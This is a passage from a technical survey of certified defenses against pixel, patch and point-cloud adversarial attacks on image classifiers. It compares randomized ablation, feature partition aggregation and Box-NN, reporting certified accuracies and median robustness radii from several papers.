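Defenses against patch attacks already use such information. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) describes derandomized smoothing, a version of randomized ablation in which the number of possible patches is small enough for the defense to examine every copy it needs. The defense can then certify a label from the vote totals alone, as the pixel certificate does. Or it can go through the possible positions of the patch and count the votes that each would leave untouched, which Zhou and colleagues describe as more precise. The patch defenses PatchGuard and BagCert take the second approach.

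Suppose that nine copies each show one vertical strip of an image, and that a patch can touch two neighboring strips. Five copies vote for panda and the other four for four different animals. No method that uses only the vote totals can certify panda, because two of the panda votes might come from neighboring strips, and a patch touching both could lower panda to 3 votes and raise another animal to 3. But if the panda votes alternate with the others, with panda at both ends, any patch touches at most one panda vote. Panda then keeps at least 4 votes and no other animal can exceed 3, so the label is certified.

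This check is much harder for scattered pixels. An attacker can choose five pixels of a CIFAR-10 image in about nine trillion ways, and each choice affects a different set of copies. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that, for this reason, the deterministic guarantees of derandomized smoothing do not scale to randomized ablation.

Another option is to change how the votes are counted. Hammoudeh and Lowd's own defense divides the pixels among separate models, so that one changed pixel can affect only one vote. They prove a tight guarantee for the ordinary vote, in which the label with the most votes wins. They then obtain larger guarantees with a run-off, in which every model chooses between the two leading labels. In their small example with four models, the run-off certifies robustness to one changed feature, while the ordinary vote certifies none. The first guarantee is still tight for the ordinary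 vote, because the run-off is a different classifier that uses the models' scores as well as their first choices.

The 2022 certificate always does at least as well as Levine and Feizi's original, which is how Hammoudeh and Lowd explain its tightness. But this is only because of the rounding, and many certificates that are not tight would also do at least as well. Levine and Feizi had not examined whether their comparison with the runner-up was tight. Since the two top-1 conditions are the same apart from the rounding, the proof of tightness also shows that this comparison could hardly be improved.

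## Measured results and later defenses

Jia and colleagues (2022) tested the certificate on 500 test images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used Levine and Feizi's public code to train two standard image networks on ablated images, ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives certified accuracy against an attacker who changes one or five pixels.

| Method | Prediction | CIFAR-10, 1 pixel | CIFAR-10, 5 pixels | ImageNet, 1 pixel | ImageNet, 5 pixels |
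|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Top-1 | 11.8% | 0% | 22.6% | 0% |
| Random replacement | Top-1 | 18.8% | 0% | 33.8% | 7.0% |
| Ablation, bound for l only | Top-1 | 70.4% | 61.0% | 60.2% | 58.6% |
| Ablation, separate bounds | Top-1 | 74.6% | 63.6% | 63.4% | 60.8% |
| Gaussian noise | Top-3 | 24.4% | 0.4% | 32.6% | 9.0% |
| Ablation, separate bounds | Top-3 | 88.6% | 78.0% | 74.0% | 69.2% |

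The Gaussian rows use Cohen and colleagues' method for top-1 and Jia and colleagues' (2019) method for top-3, with the L2 radii converted into pixels. Random replacement is Lee and colleagues' method. Jia and colleagues (2022) tried five noise levels for each of these three methods and reported the best result for each number of pixels. They kept one setting for ablation throughout, so the tuning favors the noise-based methods.

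Top-3 accuracy with ablation falls by 4.8 points on ImageNet and 10.6 points on CIFAR-10 as the number of changed pixels rises from one to five. The drop is smaller on ImageNet partly because five changed pixels affect a smaller share of the ablated copies.

Calculating these figures requires the true label, which a system in use does not have. The system could compute a radius for each of the three labels it returns, and the smallest radius would guarantee that all three stay on the list. That is a stricter requirement than keeping the true label on the list, and the paper has no figures for it.

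### Converting an L2 radius into pixels

A color pixel has three values between 0 and 1. An attacker who changes r pixels can therefore change 3r values by at most 1 each, so the total change has an L2 size of at most √(3r). To certify this way, a classifier needs an L2 radius of 1.73 for one pixel, exactly 3 for three pixels, and 3.87 for five. The converted top-1 figure for three pixels on ImageNet is 12.0%, in line with the 12% that Cohen and colleagues report for an L2 size of 3.

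With 100,000 noisy copies, even a unanimous vote only shows that the label probability is at least 99.993%. At σ = 1, the highest noise level in the test, this gives a top-1 radius of about 3.81. That is enough for four pixels but not for five, so the results at five pixels would have been zero however good the network was. Doubling σ would double this limit but reduce accuracy. Part of the gap at five pixels is therefore due to the noise levels that Jia and colleagues tried.

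The limit for top-3 is slightly higher, and five pixels fall just within it. But to certify five pixels, a label needs about 99.9% of the vote under Gaussian noise, compared with 34.6% under ablation on ImageNet.

The limit does not explain why Gaussian noise certifies less than half as many ImageNet images as ablation does even for one pixel. That gap arises because an L2 guarantee also covers many changes that a pixel attacker cannot make. A radius of 3.87 covers any change to five pixels, but it also covers a change of about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255 to every value in an ImageNet photograph. A CIFAR-10 picture has far fewer values, so the same radius covers a change of about 18 levels to every value. This probably helps explain why the converted method does even worse on CIFAR-10.

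The pixel certificate has the opposite weakness. An attacker who changes every pixel by a single brightness level is outside its guarantee.

### Other pixel certificates, and a real attack

Lee and colleagues' method is designed for L0 perturbations, but it counts each color value separately, so five pixels count as 15 changes. Levine and Feizi had already found that ablation certified larger radii than this method. On MNIST, the median certified radius was 8 pixels for ablation and 4 for Lee and colleagues' method. On ImageNet, it was 16 pixels for ablation and one color value for Lee and colleagues' method. Levine and Feizi repeated their own tests with Lee and colleagues' number of samples and confidence level, and the medians did not change.

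Chiang and colleagues (2020) track the range of values that each part of a network can take when an attacker changes the input. Their method uses no random sampling, so its guarantee is certain rather than 99.9% likely. On CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that it certified 40.0% of images against changes to one pixel and 30.8% against changes to five, compared with 74.6% and 63.6% for their own top-1 certificate.

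The pixel certificate also covers patch attacks, because a patch is one possible choice of pixels to change. Hammoudeh and Lowd compared several defenses against a 5×5-pixel patch on CIFAR-10. The 2022 certificate certified 36.4% of images, more than the 30.3% certified by Chiang and colleagues' method, which was designed for patches. The patch defense BagCert certified 60.0%, but it does not cover attacks on scattered pixels.

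Jia and colleagues (2022) applied the method to 3D shapes as well as images. They used ModelNet40, a collection of shapes from 40 classes in which each shape is represented as a cloud of points. They kept 16 points per copy and used PointNet, a network for point clouds, as the base classifier. With 10 modified points, the certified accuracy was 77.9% for top-1 and 90.1% for top-3. With 50 modified points, it was 57.0% for top-1 and 77.5% for top-3.

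All these figures are lower limits on robustness. To find an upper limit, Levine and Feizi attacked their own MNIST classifier with the Pointwise attack, which needs only the classifier's outputs. They ran it ten times on each of 275 images and kept the best result. The median successful attack changed 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an unprotected network and 22 for the best earlier defense. The median certificate was only 8 pixels, and a better attack might succeed with fewer than 31, so the classifier's true median robustness lies between 8 and 31 pixels.

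### Where the improvement comes from

For top-1 predictions, the new theorem adds no measurable improvement. The separate bounds from SimuEM raise certified accuracy when five pixels are perturbed by 2.2 percentage points on ImageNet and 2.6 on CIFAR-10, or 11 and 13 more images out of 500.

In the paper's tables, Levine and Feizi's method with SimuEM has exactly the same scores as the new method. Jia and colleagues (2022) used their own radius formula for both, but this makes little difference because it differs from Levine and Feizi's formula only in the rounding step.

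The top-3 experiments do not show how much the joint bound on the rivals contributes. They compare the method only with the Gaussian method, and the top-1 results suggest that most of the difference comes from replacing Gaussian noise with ablation. Comparing the full theorem with the simple rule, p − Δ > 1/(k+1), on the same ablated copies would be more informative, but the paper does not include this test.

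Hammoudeh and Lowd found a much larger top-1 improvement over Levine and Feizi. On CIFAR-10, the best median certified radius was 10 pixels for the 2022 version and 7 for the original. They credit the tighter analysis, but in their detailed results the difference appears only when the copies show few pixels, which suggests another cause.

| Pixels kept | Accuracy without an attack (2022 version) | Median radius, original | Median radius, 2022 version |
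|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 88.6% | 2 | 2 |
| 75 | 78.1% | 7 | 7 |
| 50 | 72.8% | 7 | 8 |
| 25 | 68.1% | 6 | 9 |
| 15 | 64.7% | 3 | 10 |
| 10 | 61.7% | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 51.8% | 0 | 3 |

The table also shows that e, the number of pixels kept, controls a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. With 50 pixels kept, 27.0% of the test images were certified against changes to 13 pixels, the maximum at that setting. With 10 kept, 47.5% were certified at 13 pixels, and a few at 65.

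The gap between the two versions probably arises because Levine and Feizi's experiments used the majority condition, p − Δ > 0.5. With only 15 pixels visible, the base classifier makes many mistakes, and the correct label often wins without a majority. Certifying 10 pixels at that setting requires about 64% of the vote under the majority condition, but only a lead of about 28 percentage points under the runner-up condition. A label with 45% of the vote meets the runner-up condition if no rival has more than 15%.

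The 2022 paper makes the same comparison by testing its method with and without SimuEM. Without SimuEM, Jia and colleagues set the rival's upper bound to 1 − p, which turns the runner-up condition into the majority condition. They made the comparison only on CIFAR-10 with 50 pixels kept, where Hammoudeh and Lowd also found a difference of just one pixel. Separate bounds therefore help more in practice than the 2022 paper suggests, because they make it worthwhile to show the classifier fewer pixels. But this benefit does not depend on the new theorem, because Levine and Feizi had already proved the runner-up condition.

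### Separate models instead of random copies

Hammoudeh and Lowd's own defense, feature partition aggregation, replaces the random copies with separate models for different groups of pixels. If the top label has 60 votes and the runner-up has 31, an attacker who changes 14 pixels can change at most 14 votes. The top label still leads 46 to 45, so the certified radius is 14.

On CIFAR-10, the best version used 115 models, each given about nine pixels. Its median certified radius was 13 pixels, compared with 10 for the 2022 certificate. Certifying an image took 0.0073 seconds instead of 5.4 because it required 115 model runs rather than 100,000. Its guarantee is also deterministic, with no chance of error from an unlucky sample.

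With 115 random groups of pixels and an ordinary vote, Hammoudeh and Lowd certified 49.6% of images at 10 pixels, just short of the half needed for a median of 10. Giving each model evenly spaced pixels raised the median to 11, and adding the run-off raised it to 13. So the gain over ablation seems to come more from the spacing and the run-off than from using separate models.

This defense also covers attacks on the training data. If an attacker alters one pixel position in every training image, only the model that uses that position can change. With 180 models, Hammoudeh and Lowd certified 41.0% of CIFAR-10 test images against changes at any 25 positions, even if the attacker alters them in all 50,000 training images. This guarantee assumes the training labels are correct, since every model uses the same labels and a wrong label could affect them all. They describe a variant that also divides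 the labels among the models.

Such attacks are more realistic for tables of measurements, where each column may come from a different sensor or supplier. On a weather dataset with 128 features, the median for feature partition aggregation was 4 features, compared with 1 for the 2022 certificate. Some of this advantage comes from the type of model, because feature partition aggregation can use decision trees, which often work well on tables, whereas ablation needs a model that can learn from inputs with missing values. When Hammoudeh and Lowd used linear models for both methods, the median was 3 for feature partition aggregation and 1 for ablation.

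The main drawback is training time. On a single machine, the 115 models took about ten times as long to train as one ablation model, although several machines could share the work. Each model also cannot detect patterns that involve pixels from different groups. At the setting with the best median, accuracy without an attack was 62.4%, compared with 64.7% for ablation and 95.4% for an ordinary network that uses the whole image. On MNIST, the median rose from 10 to 12, but accuracy fell from 93.1% to 87.2%. On CIFAR-10, using only 40 models gave a better balance, with a median of 10, the same as for ablation, and accuracy of 75.0%.

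Hammoudeh and Lowd also extend the ordinary vote to top-k predictions. Their algorithm repeatedly moves one vote from the label in question to the label just outside the top k, and counts how many votes it can move before the original label drops out. Suppose 15 models give 6 votes to ship, 5 to airplane, 3 to truck and 1 to car. Moving one vote from ship to truck leaves ship in the top two, with 5 votes to truck's 4. Moving a second puts truck ahead, so the top-2 radius for ship is 1. They prove that no attacker can do better than this algorithm in the worst case. As in the 2022 certificate, the rival labels have to share the votes that the attacker controls. Their main results are for top-1, so they can't be compared directly with the top-3 figures in the 2022 paper.

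### A classifier made of boxes

In *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) prove that a classifier can resist L0 perturbations only if most images of at least one class lie within a small part of the space of all possible images. Ablation does not use this property, so they designed a classifier that does, without voting.

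Their classifier, Box-NN, stores a set of labeled boxes, each of which specifies an allowed range for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges, and the image receives the label of the nearest box. Changing one pixel changes each distance by at most 1. If a handwritten 7 has 20 pixels outside the nearest box for 7 and 47 outside the nearest box for any other digit, the margin is 27. An attacker who changes 13 pixels can at most raise the first distance to 33 and lower the second to 34, so the label remains 7. The certificate is deterministic and requires only counting.

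The next table compares median certified radii for top-1 predictions, in pixels, from Hammoudeh and Lowd and Pal and colleagues.

| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation, original version | 8 | 7 |
| Ablation, 2022 version | 10 | 10 |
| Separate models, ordinary vote | 9 | 11 |
| Separate models, run-off | 12 | 13 |
| Box-NN | 13 | – |

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, Box-NN had a median certified robustness of 22 pixels, compared with 16 for the original ablation method. Its advantage is at larger perturbations, and some settings of the voting methods certify more images when the attacker changes only a few pixels.

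The boxes are hard to learn. Pal and colleagues start with boxes centered on randomly chosen training images and adjust them by gradient descent. Because the distance is a count, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so they have to train on smoother approximations. They report that this works for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but becomes harder on more complicated datasets, and they give no results for CIFAR-10. Neither they nor Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their defenses on ImageNet, where ablation needs only one trained network.
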